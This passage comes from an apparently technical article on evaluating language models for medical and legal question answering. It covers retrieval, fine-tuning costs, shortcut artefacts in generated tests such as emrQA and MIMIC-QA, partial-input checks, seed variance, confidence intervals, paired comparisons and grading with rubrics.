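Some of these questions may have been in the models' training data, and the multiple-choice format also raises scores. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from the exam questions, average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models specialised for medicine fell the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. Larger models' lead over smaller ones from the same company grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. A hospital that needs free-text answers should therefore not choose a small model based on its multiple-choice exam scores.

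Fine-tuning can still help. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), medical fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's average score on a group of medical benchmarks from 74.7% to 81.0%. But the fine-tuned model scored only 72.3% on MedQA, about 20 points below the newer and smaller Qwen 3.5 9B without fine-tuning. The two studies may have prompted the models differently, but the gap is large enough that it seems worth trying a newer model before fine-tuning an old one. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 70.2% on PubMedQA before fine-tuning, slightly more than BioLinkBERT did with BioGraphletQA's examples.

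### Adding retrieved documents

A system can also use retrieval, which searches a collection of documents and puts the results in the prompt. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested this in medicine with five open models, ten datasets, four search methods and four collections. Retrieval usually changed the average score by no more than one or two points, and it often made small models worse at multiple choice. Mistral-7B fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection.

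Better search results would not help every model. For 100 PubMedQA questions, the team used only search results that a model judge considered sufficient to answer the question. With one search method, accuracy rose from 41% to 66% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but fell from 38% to 35% for Qwen2.5-72B. Adding 20 unrelated documents cut Llama's score to 26%. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on medical data helped significantly on MedQA, while retrieval from textbook-style material did not.

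These tests mostly cover general medical knowledge, much of which a model has already learned. But the answer to a question about one patient's dose is only in that patient's record, so the system has to find it there.

Legal results vary more. In Shin's tests on the Japanese bar exam, retrieval added 17 to 25 points out of 175. Fine-tuning on 150 of the model's own correct answers, along with 91 contract reviews, added another three to eight points per run. Fine-tuning on 15,000 generated examples did not help, according to Shin because their short answers taught the model to stop reasoning. The finished system scored 129 points on the 2024 exam and 130 on the 2026 exam. Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger commercial model, scored 173 and 171.

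Retrieval helped much less with German exam essays. *GPBam* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) used 81 unpublished public-law cases, each requiring a full legal opinion. Without retrieval, 32 models scored between 4.8 and 76.4 out of 100. Retrieval was tested on seven of them and added at most 4.1 points, with no significant gain for three. The search found at most 24% of the provisions cited in the reference solutions, but supplying nearly all of them directly still added only two to six points. The difference from the Japanese bar exam is plausible, because a statement in that exam often depends on the wording of one article, while an essay writer has to recognise the issues and apply dozens of provisions to the facts.

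Free-text answers are a weak point in law too. The best of the 15 models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but its free-text answers scored only 0.447 out of 1 on an automatic measure of correctness. That score doesn't mean 55% of them were wrong. Fine-tuning may help in law, since models that Bashir and colleagues trained on carefully generated examples answered German legal questions better than the baselines did.

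### A decision procedure with costs

The costs below assume the same $150 an hour and five minutes per example, and $3 an hour for a graphics processor.

1. Have experts write 200 test questions ($2,500). Calculate the score for always giving the most common answer.
2. Test a current large model and the best open model that fits on the available hardware. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $8.89 to run GPT-5.6 Luna, one of their two strongest models, on 3,076 questions, so 200 short questions cost less than a dollar. If a model is accurate enough and the privacy rules allow its use, stop here.
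3. For questions that the model got wrong, put the right passage in the prompt by hand. If most of the answers are now correct, build a retrieval system. If they are still wrong, better search won't help much.
4. If the model still isn't good enough, have experts write another 200 examples ($2,500). Keep 50 for development and fine-tune on the rest.
5. Add 1,000 generated examples, then 3,000, then 10,000, training three times with each amount and finishing on the real ones. Generating 10,000 costs $100 to $200, and nine runs of ten hours cost $270. Stop when the development score stops rising.
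6. If the score is still too low, pay for another 100 expert examples before generating more.

Steps 4 and 5 cost about $3,000. At the prices Nananukul and Kejriwal paid, 1,000 questions cost $2.89 with GPT-5.6 Luna and five cents with Llama 3.1 8B. Even if fine-tuning made the small model just as accurate, it would take over a million questions to recover the $3,000. Long patient records cost more to process, so it would take fewer questions about them to break even. For short questions, confidentiality or a clear gain in accuracy is a better reason to fine-tune than saving money.

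## Shortcuts that make generated questions easy

A generated test set can inflate a score even without leakage. If one method writes both the training and the test questions, both sets will share its patterns, and a model can learn those patterns instead of the medicine or law. Suppose a generator makes the correct option the longest of four in 55% of its questions. A model that learns to pick the longest option will score 55% on more questions from that generator, compared with 25% for guessing. On an exam without this pattern, it would score only about 25%. A similar effect may explain why a small legal model beat a larger one on generated questions but mostly trailed it on PrivacyQA.

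Several patterns in generated questions can act as shortcuts. A question written from a passage often copies words from it. Templates repeat one sentence with different drug names. The correct option may be longer or more carefully qualified than the wrong ones, probably because its writer had to make sure it was true. One answer may be much more common than the others, as "yes" is in PubMedQA's generated labels.

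Human question writers can also favor one answer position. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) used 2,816 single-answer questions from MedMCQA, which come from human-written exams. The correct answer was A for 33.7% of them, so always answering A would beat random guessing by almost nine percentage points. But an exam usually has many authors with different habits, while a single prompt can produce a hundred thousand questions with the same habit.

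### emrQA: a million questions from 680 templates

The best-documented case is emrQA, the clinical dataset whose broken-off answers came up earlier. Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018), in *emrQA*, wanted a large set of questions about patient records without having doctors write each one. They used four steps:

1. They collected about 6,700 questions from medical experts, including 976 from a poll of physicians at the Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former American soldiers.
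2. A program replaced the drugs, tests and illnesses with placeholders, so "What is the dosage of insulin?" became "What is the dosage of MEDICATION?" Experts corrected the results, leaving 680 templates.
3. A physician wrote a formal description of what each template asks for, such as the dose attached to a medication.
4. A program filled the templates from existing annotations. For earlier research competitions, experts had already marked items such as drugs, doses and diagnoses in hospital notes. If they had marked nitroglycerin with a dose of 40 mg, the program asked for the dosage of nitroglycerin and stored the whole line as the answer.

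This produced nearly 1.3 million questions with formal descriptions. Pampari and colleagues counted 455,837 question–answer pairs, probably because they counted different wordings of a question as one. In their 2020 audit, Yue and colleagues counted 904,592 questions in the part about relations between illnesses, tests and treatments, and 222,957 in the part about medication. The relation questions came from only 139 templates, an average of about 6,500 questions per template.

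The method almost guaranteed that questions and answers would share words, because the program took the drug's name from a line in the record, put it in the question and stored that line as the answer. A model can answer "Has this patient ever been on Flagyl?" by searching the record for "Flagyl". Yue's team sampled 50 pairs each from the medication and relation parts and found the question's key phrase in 96% and 100% of the answers, respectively.

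Most of the questions were also redundant. The team trained DocReader, a 2017 model that marks answer spans, on samples of different sizes. A 20% sample of the medication questions worked about as well as the full set, and so did a 5% sample of the relation questions. Each of these samples contains about 31,000 questions.

On the relation test set, DocReader reached an F1 of 94.85. Human answers to a sample of these questions scored 95.4 against the stored answers, so the task looked almost solved. To test DocReader on other questions, medical experts wrote 50 about notes from a different collection, MIMIC-III. Twelve used the existing templates with new illnesses or treatments, 21 reworded existing questions, and 17 asked something new. The table also includes ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on clinical notes.

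| Test questions | Number | DocReader, exact match | DocReader, F1 | ClinicalBERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA relation test set | 181,464 | 86.94 | 94.85 | 93.06 |
| Old templates, new notes | 12 | 58.33 | 71.62 | 73.12 |
| Reworded questions, new notes | 21 | 38.09 | 57.28 | 62.04 |
| New questions, new notes | 17 | 29.41 | 35.35 | 48.79 |
| All 50 expert questions | 50 | 40.00 | 53.27 | 60.19 |

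These groups are very small, with DocReader's exact matches at 7 of 12, 8 of 21 and 5 of 17. The 95% confidence intervals for its true rate are 32% to 81% on the template questions and 13% to 53% on the new ones, so the steady decline down the table is plausible but not certain. The overall fall from 87% to 40% is much too large to be chance.

Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole drop in scores. The new notes may be written differently, and the experts chose their own answer spans, while emrQA stores whole lines. A model trained on whole lines could find the right place and still miss the exact span. But that would affect all three groups, so it can't easily explain why F1 was 36 points lower on new questions than on template questions.

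### How MIMIC-QA reversed a comparison of prompts

An artefact in the test set can also make a worse method look better. Bai and colleagues tested their prompts on MIMIC-QA as well as RadQA. MIMIC-QA has 1,287 questions about 36 discharge summaries, the reports that hospitals write when patients go home. A model wrote 975 of the questions, and medical students checked them. The students wrote the other 312 after reading the full documents. Every question has an answer, and 98.8% of the questions share words with the document.

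On RadQA, the instruction to avoid the report's words worked better than the simpler instruction to start each question with a different word. On MIMIC-QA, the simpler instruction did better, by 8.2 points of F1 with Llama3-8B as the generator and by 3.8 with GPT-4o. The Llama3-8B scores on MIMIC-QA varied a lot between runs, but the ranking was the same with both generators.

Bai and colleagues attribute the reversal to the model that wrote most of MIMIC-QA's questions. It had been trained to vary their first words, which the simpler instruction also asks for. A team that tested only on MIMIC-QA would have rejected the prompt that works better for doctors who ask about reports they haven't read.

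When a symptom appears in both the header data and the main text of a MIMIC-QA record, the gold answer tends to be the one in the header. GPT-4o, without training on the dataset, often answered from the main text and reached an F1 of only 58.5. A model trained on similar data could learn to prefer the header and score higher without getting any better at finding symptoms.

Bai's team also declined to compare their scores with those in the original MIMIC-QA paper, where the same question generator had produced the training data and most of the test set. They considered this an unfair advantage.

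### Seven checks for shortcuts

The checks below look for different habits. The first three hide part of the input, and researchers call them partial-input tests.

| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the passage | Give the model only the question and any options | It still beats the most common answer |
| Hide the question | Give it only the passage and any options | It still finds many answers |
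| Show only the options | Remove both the question and the passage | It beats guessing after a correction for position |
| Word-overlap rule | Mark the sentence that shares most words with the question | The rule scores nearly as well as the model |
| Synonym swap | Replace medical or legal terms in the question | The score falls sharply |
| Split by overlap | Score questions with and without shared words separately | The model does well only where words are shared |
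| Fresh questions | Have experts write new ones without using the generator | The score is far lower than on the generated test |

Checks that hide part of the input work best with a model trained or prompted specifically for the reduced input. A model set up to answer from a passage may do badly without one simply because the format is unfamiliar.

### Hiding the passage

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) popularized checking a dataset for shortcuts by giving a classifier only part of the input. It examined datasets in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true, might be true or must be false given the first. Crowdworkers had written the second sentences, and a simple classifier that saw only those sentences still got many of the labels right.

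Sentences written by experts can also contain clues to the right label. For MedNLI, physicians read statements from the histories of intensive-care patients and wrote a true, a possible and a false sentence for each. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports an F1 of 61.9 for a classifier that saw only these sentences, not the patient's history. The same method scored 67.0 and 53.9 on two datasets written by crowdworkers.

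In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) scored 62.6 with a similar classifier, compared with 33.3 for guessing, and looked for the writing habits that made this possible. To write a true sentence, the physicians often replaced a specific term with a broader one, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin. For a possible one, they tended to add a common condition or cause, such as obesity or smoking. For a false one, they often wrote that an intensive care patient was fine, for example that the heart rhythm was normal. Of the pairs that fitted this last pattern, 83.8% were labelled false.

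They then used a filter that repeatedly trains simple classifiers and sets aside the pairs these classifiers label correctly too often. On the remaining difficult pairs, the classifier that was not given the patient's history scored 0.40 on a scale of 0 to 1, close to the 0.37 from always choosing the most common label. The filter had removed most of the clues that classifier could exploit, though a stronger model might still find others.

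In medical image questions, the image takes the place of the passage. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on six multiple-choice datasets. Average accuracy was 62.63% with everything visible and 53.96% without the image. It was 43.84% with only the image and options, and 29.71% with only the options. The 53.96% isn't evidence that a model can read an X-ray, though much of it may reflect real medical knowledge, because a description of the patient's symptoms often narrows down the diagnosis.

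### Showing only the options

Multiple-choice questions allow a stricter check, in which the model sees only the answer options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that language models tested this way on general benchmarks could often beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer.

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 could pick the right answer without seeing the question. On 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges, it did so 38.3% of the time. Simple rules scored lower: 28.9% for always answering A, 27.8% for choosing the longest option and 30.1% for choosing the option with the most words.

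One question is which acts a child under 14 may perform independently. The correct option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong option is "various everyday transactions". Only the correct option is a phrase from the civil code, so a model that has learned the code's wording can pick it without seeing the question.

A preference for one position can look like the same ability. Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92% of the questions and scored 29.2%, simply because A was correct more often than the other letters. Ovcharov therefore moved the correct option to each position in turn. If a model chooses A, B, C and D with fixed probabilities whatever the options say, its accuracy with the correct option in each position equals the probability for that position. The average is then:

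(p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D) / 4 = 1/4

Any accuracy above 25% on this measure has to come from the content of the options.

Ovcharov also tried to clean the exam. Haiku answered each question eight times from the options alone, shown in random order, and Ovcharov removed the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, also from the options alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as far above chance, while most of the 18 models not used in the filtering were within about three points of chance. Having a model rewrite the wrong options didn't work either. Accuracy fell to 16.8%, and a score that far below chance means the options still carry a clue, since a model could learn to avoid the ones that look right.

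Teams often filter generated multiple-choice questions with a single model, but Ovcharov's result suggests that one model is not enough. Round-trip filtering may even increase the share of questions whose options give away the answer, because those questions are more likely to pass.

LEXam, a set of law-school exam questions, showed no such problem. Its options are combinations such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it. A generator could use the same format, although this format suits some subjects better than others.

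### Changing the options

Hiding the question shows that a clue exists but doesn't identify it. Wang and colleagues edited individual clues and measured the effect on accuracy. In 306 questions where the correct option was clearly longer or more specific than the others, they used GPT-5.4 to even out the options while aiming to keep the same answer correct, and average accuracy fell by 6.58 points. Removing words such as "always" and "never" that made wrong options implausible lowered accuracy by 3.50 points, and evening out phrases about location or direction lowered it by 4.77. Experts considered 142 of 150 sampled edits medically valid. Some of the drop may still come from edits that made wrong options more convincing in other ways.

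The team also filtered and repaired questions to make a set of 1,000 with fewer shortcuts. Accuracy without the image fell to 5.21%, far below what guessing would normally get. As with the rewritten Ukrainian options, the selection seems to have gone too far, leaving questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer.

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues changed the format more drastically in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026). In some questions they replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct". In others the model had to list every true statement instead of choosing a ready-made combination. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.5 points on the English versions of the exams and 31.0 on the Polish ones.

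Clues in the options had raised scores by at most the size of that drop, because the new format is also harder. A random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, but a random guess at which of four statements are true is right only about 7% of the time, even if at least one must be true. A doctor who is sure of three statements and unsure of the fourth might also get the original question right and the new one wrong.

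One model, MediPhi-Instruct, scored 3.8 points higher on the altered Polish questions. Lasik and colleagues traced this to the model's tendency to choose "None of the answers is correct", which was always the right answer in one group of altered questions. Their repair had created a new frequent answer, which they could have avoided by mixing in questions where another option was correct.

### Word overlap, synonyms and fresh questions

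A word-overlap rule needs no training and takes an afternoon to write. For extractive questions, it ignores common words such as "the" and picks the sentence that shares the most remaining words with the question. This rule could do well on a dataset like emrQA, where nearly every answer contains the question's key phrase, although it can't choose between two lines that both mention the drug in the question.

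A program can try to answer multiple-choice questions about law by searching the statutes for the options. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the opening words of each option. In 19.6% of the questions, exactly one option appeared word for word, and that option was correct in 65.1% of those cases. The search answered only 12.8% of all questions correctly (0.196 × 0.651), so copied wording can't explain Haiku's score of 38.3%.

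Replacing terms with synonyms tests whether a model depends on the same word appearing in both the question and the text. Yue's team used a medical dictionary to do this in the relation test questions, so that "Flagyl" might become its generic name, "metronidazole". Giving DocReader extra information about how medical terms are related then raised F1 on the altered questions by about 5%. The original test gave little reason to add this information, since the words already matched. A clinician should check a sample of the replacements, because a dictionary may list terms as equivalent that doctors use differently.

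Splitting the scores by word overlap, as Bai's team did on RadQA, takes little extra work if the test set contains questions both with and without shared words. MIMIC-QA has only about 15 questions without shared words, so researchers would learn very little from splitting its scores. The shortage of such questions is itself a reason to be cautious about those scores.

New questions written by experts are the most convincing check because they don't require guessing the shortcut in advance. At five minutes each, 50 questions take just over four hours to write. The writers should know what a doctor or client would know before reading the document, and they shouldn't see the generated questions. With 50 questions, the margin of error on accuracy is up to 14 points either way, so the test can detect a large drop like emrQA's but can't confirm a five-point gain.

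### Can a model reason without the question?

A high score on a partial-input test doesn't prove that the model is using a shortcut. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from three general benchmarks, and all 12 scored well above chance. The researchers then read 180 explanations that three of the models had written while choosing answers to school science questions.

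Some explanations were shallow. For example, one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, noticed what the options had in common or tried to work out the missing question. When they guessed the question, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they then answered correctly, but only 9% of the time if they answered wrongly. A student who knows the subject might also answer this way without seeing the question.

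A model's written explanation may not show what determined its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked the explanations in several ways, including testing whether another model could predict the answer from the explanation, and they treat them as tentative evidence. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, though none of the questions they guessed matched an original word for word.

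The reply is persuasive for exams like the Ukrainian one, because recognising the civil code's own phrase among four options takes legal knowledge, even if it isn't the knowledge the question was meant to test. It is less persuasive for a small model fine-tuned on generated questions. If the model's accuracy on the options alone jumps after fine-tuning, it has more likely learned patterns in the generator's options than learned to reconstruct the questions. Comparing that accuracy before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

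Reading the explanations can also help repair a question. In one example, the question asked for the best demonstration of a reaction that gives off heat. Without seeing the question, a model chose the correct answer, a car engine, because the other options were kitchen items. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer from the options alone.

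### Whether machine-written tests rank models correctly

A test made of generated questions could still be useful if the questions were too easy but it ranked models correctly. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, examined this with two human-written reading tests. CondaQA is about the implications of negated statements, and DROP is about quantities. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions for both under similar guidelines, and the researchers kept only those they judged valid.

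In a separate comparison, 16 language-technology researchers rated the generated questions valid slightly more often than the human-written ones, but the generated questions were easier for every model. The table shows accuracy on CondaQA and F1 on DROP.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
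| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1 and opposite rankings give −1. ρ is 1 for DROP and −0.3 for CondaQA, where it is low mainly because GPT-4o moved from last place to first. Chance may have contributed, since all five scores on the generated CondaQA questions are within eight points of each other.

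Two other papers are more favourable. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports an average rank correlation of 0.966 between its generated benchmarks and human ones. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports 0.923 for one set of questions written by Llama 4 Maverick. In the same paper, however, GPT-4.1-mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%, and the ordinary correlation between scores on that test and on the human one was only 0.276. The choice of generator therefore matters, and a team needs some human questions to check whether it chose well.

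Generated passages cause another problem when the test involves search. *SHELF* (2026), a machine-written benchmark for bibliographic tasks, cites evidence that search models rank text written by language models above equivalent human text. This bias may affect the benchmark's own rankings by an unknown amount.

A generated test can also have a high rank correlation and still misjudge whether augmentation helped. If it ranks twelve models correctly except for swapping two neighbours, Σd² is 2 and ρ is still 0.993. But those neighbours could be the same model with and without generated training data, which is the comparison an augmentation study needs to get right. Patterns shared by the training and test questions can do the most harm when models are close. In the emrQA audit, DocReader was 1.8 F1 points ahead of ClinicalBERT on the template questions and 6.9 points behind it on the experts'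 50 questions.

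## Measuring whether the gain is real

Every augmentation study depends on comparing a model trained with generated examples to the same model trained without them. In 2023, Samuel and colleagues reported that examples from GPT-4 improved exact match on COVID-QA by 23%. Their models are long out of date, but teams still report gains in much the same way, so the study is good to practise on.

### From 23% to 17 questions

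GPT-4 wrote everything in the new examples, including the passages. The team first showed it one or two real passages and asked for a similar one. They then gave it the new passage with one or two real examples and asked for a question whose answer appeared in that passage. They made four training sets, using either one or two samples, with and without round-trip filtering. T5, an older question generator, wrote a fifth set for comparison. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa on each set and measured exact match on COVID-QA, PolicyQA and TechQA (computer support questions).

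| Dataset | Real training examples | Real only | With T5's examples | With the best GPT-4 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 1,461 | 25.81 | 19.71 | 31.90 |
| PolicyQA | 17,056 | 30.56 | 30.08 | 32.18 |
| TechQA | 388 | 11.11 | 44.44 | 22.22 |

The 23% gain on COVID-QA is relative. The score rose from 25.81% to 31.90%, a gain of 6.09 percentage points. The reported 5% gain on PolicyQA is 1.62 points. All the COVID-QA scores fit a test set of 279 questions. If that is the size, the model went from 72 right answers to 89.

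The TechQA test set had nine questions, so 11.11% is one right answer and 44.44% is four. In the first version of the paper, Samuel's team credited the best TechQA score to training on the original examples, but in their table, T5's examples got that score and the original examples tied for last. The team also described PolicyQA as questions about American immigration and travel policy, but the samples in the paper's appendix show that it covers website privacy policies. One PolicyQA training set grew from 60,306 to 63,704 examples after filtering, which should be impossible. These problems don't prove that the COVID-QA scores are wrong, but they are a good reason to check a paper's claims against its tables.

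One generated passage in the appendix states that human and mosquito genomes are over 99% identical, which is false. The example passed round-trip filtering because GPT-4 only had to find the same answer in the same passage. A model that answers from memory might learn the false claim.

### Repeating the real examples

RoBERTa was trained for five passes over each training set, in batches of 16. That comes to about 457 updates with the 1,461 real COVID-QA examples, and about 1,974 with the best GPT-4 set, which brought the total to 6,316 examples. The augmented model therefore received 4.3 times as many updates, and some of its gain may come from the extra training alone.

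A simple control is to train another model on only the real examples for 1,974 updates, or nearly 22 passes. If it also reaches 31.90%, the generated examples added nothing except training time. The set generated by T5 is weak evidence that longer training doesn't explain the gain, because it had 8,069 examples and the score still fell. But T5's questions may have been bad enough to hide a benefit from longer training.

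Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024) ran this control for text classification in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*. They started with about 10 or 20 labelled sentences from each of five datasets. They tuned the learning rate on the real data and trained the model until it had gone 50 passes without improving. The table shows the average score over the five datasets, with 15 runs for each result.

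| Added to the real examples | About 10 real examples | About 20 real examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Exact copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| Random word edits (EDA) | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Back-translation | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| New sentences from GPT-3.5, with three samples in the prompt | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| More real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Rewording training sentences did no better than copying them. New sentences from GPT-3.5 helped, but less than additional real sentences did. Much of the apparent benefit of rewording in earlier papers seems to have come from badly trained baselines. On one dataset of voice commands, better tuning raised the baseline's score without augmentation from the published 48.6 to 66.8.

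Piedboeuf and Langlais warn that their results may not hold for question answering. In the BioASQ experiments, altered examples led to higher development-set scores than the same number of real ones, which gives some reason to think the results don't hold fully. Even so, a team that reports a gain from rewording should include the copying control, which takes only one more training run per seed.

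The baseline also needs as much tuning as the augmented model. If a team tries ten learning rates with the generated data and one without it, the comparison favours the generated data.

### Several seeds and one final test

Two training runs on the same data give different models because the random seed affects the order of the examples and the starting values of any new layer. In the classification experiments, the standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.6 to 3.0 points. If it is 1.5, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so one run can beat another by four points through luck. With five runs of each version, the 95% margin on the difference between the averages is about 1.9 points.

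A team should report the average of those runs, because the best of five would be about 1.7 points higher in this example. It should also use the same seeds for both versions.

Choosing among settings has a similar effect. If a team tests 12 useless settings at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one looks helpful is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, assuming the tests are independent. The usual precaution is to choose the setting on the development set, then run the chosen model and the baseline on the test set once. Comparing several models on the test questions requires a stricter threshold. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found that rankings of six models held up only when the analysis compared them question by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

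The first version of the 2023 paper calls the best COVID-QA results "validation results", so the team may have picked the best result using the same questions it reported scores on. That would not explain much of the gain, because training with any of the four GPT-4 sets led to between 86 and 89 right answers, well above the 72 from real data alone.

### How much a score can vary

A test set is a sample of the questions that people might ask, and another sample would give a different score. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in 95% of such samples. For an observed accuracy p on n independent questions, the textbook interval is:

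p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For one right answer out of nine, this gives −9% to 32%, and accuracy can't be negative. If the model gets every question right, the interval has no width at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated data and found it too narrow on small test sets. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

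(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval is 2% to 44% for one right answer out of nine and 19% to 73% for four out of nine. These ranges overlap so much that the TechQA scores can't show which training set was better.

On COVID-QA, the number of right answers rose from 72 to 89. If those scores had come from two separate groups of 279 questions, the 95% interval for the gain would run from −1.4 to +13.6 percentage points, which includes zero, so chance could not be ruled out.

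### Comparing answers question by question

Both models answered the same questions, however, and a paired test makes use of that. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to tell them apart. Let b be the number that only the augmented model gets right and c the number that only the baseline gets right. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

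Here b − c is 17. If b is 37 and c is 20, the 95% interval for the gain is 0.8 to 11.3 points. If b is 57 and c is 40, it is −0.8 to 13.0. The gain is distinguishable from zero only if b + c, the number of questions on which the models disagreed, is below about 75. Readers can't calculate this number from the two totals, but they could if each model's answer to every question were published.

When the two models disagree on only a few questions, it is better to treat each disagreement as a coin toss. If the augmented model wins eight of ten, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. For F1, a team can subtract the baseline's score from the augmented model's on each question and find the standard error of the mean difference.

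Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions. The more the models agree on which questions are hard, the more it helps. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of questions would. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

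A team can also plan the size of its test set in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain g when the models disagree on a share d of the questions, it needs about 7.84 × d/g² questions. For a five-point gain (g = 0.05) and 20% disagreement (d = 0.2), that is roughly 630 questions, more than many medical and legal test sets contain.

### Questions that share a document

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. COVID-QA has about 14 questions per article, and a model that misunderstands an article may get many of its questions wrong. If the team split the data by article, its 279 test questions came from only about 20 articles.

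With m questions per document and a correlation ρ between the scores of questions that share one, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.1 and m is 14, the design effect is 2.3. The interval becomes about 1.5 times as wide, and 279 questions give about as much information as 121 independent ones. The right value of ρ depends on the test. In Miller's examples, allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP but raised it by only 10% on another.

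Reusing templates to generate test questions can make a score much less precise. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scored a model on sets of 100 school maths problems generated from templates. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. A medical test generated from a few templates could be just as imprecise, even with thousands of questions.

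Resampling by document allows for these links without a formula:

1. List the test documents and both models' scores on every question.
2. Draw as many documents as the test set has, at random and with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Keep all the questions for each document drawn, and calculate the gain.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gains is the interval.

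The groups to keep together are the same as when splitting the data, such as all questions about one patient or all rewordings of one question.

The method is less reliable with few documents. In Qiu's maths experiment, 95% intervals from resampling contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On programming tasks from two software projects, they contained it 53% of the time. PrivacyQA's test questions come from eight policies, so resampling would probably give intervals that are too narrow. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other data and widening the ordinary interval accordingly.

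### Where word overlap fails

A statistically solid gain can still have little medical or legal value, because the score may not reflect whether answers are correct. Suppose the gold answer is "no known drug allergies" and the model answers "known drug allergies". Precision is 3/3 and recall is 3/4, so F1 is 0.86 even though the answer means the opposite. The answer "none" would be right but score zero.

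The problem gets worse as answers get longer. If a 14-word answer loses only the word "not", F1 is 0.96. In law, "the landlord may end the lease" scores 0.89 against "the landlord may not end the lease".

Training on generated examples can raise both exact match and F1 by teaching a model how long the gold answers usually are and where they start. That is useful if a doctor needs exactly those words, but it doesn't mean the model understands the text better. A team can check whether it does by separately counting errors in negation, numbers, drug names and sides of the body, before and after augmentation. If F1 rises by eight points but these errors don't become less common, the system is probably no safer.

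### Experts and rubrics

An expert who reads the whole answer can notice an error that nobody anticipated. But two experts may weigh the same fault differently, and a single overall grade doesn't show what improved.

A rubric lists in advance what earns or loses points. For the German tenant with the broken heating, it might give two points for stating that the rent falls automatically, one for citing section 536 and one for advising the tenant to notify the landlord. It might subtract three for telling the tenant to stop paying altogether. Graders agree more easily on such points, and the team can see whether augmentation improved the legal content of the answers or only the citations. A rubric misses any error that its author didn't list, so it is sensible to have experts grade a sample without it as well and compare the results.

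Language models can grade thousands of answers against a rubric, but the scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges grade two small models that coach dental hygiene students. The rubric covered seven qualities, including correctness, completeness and safety. One model's average for correctness ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 across the five judges, while no judge put the two models more than 0.036 apart. A score from one judge therefore can't be used as the baseline for a score from another.

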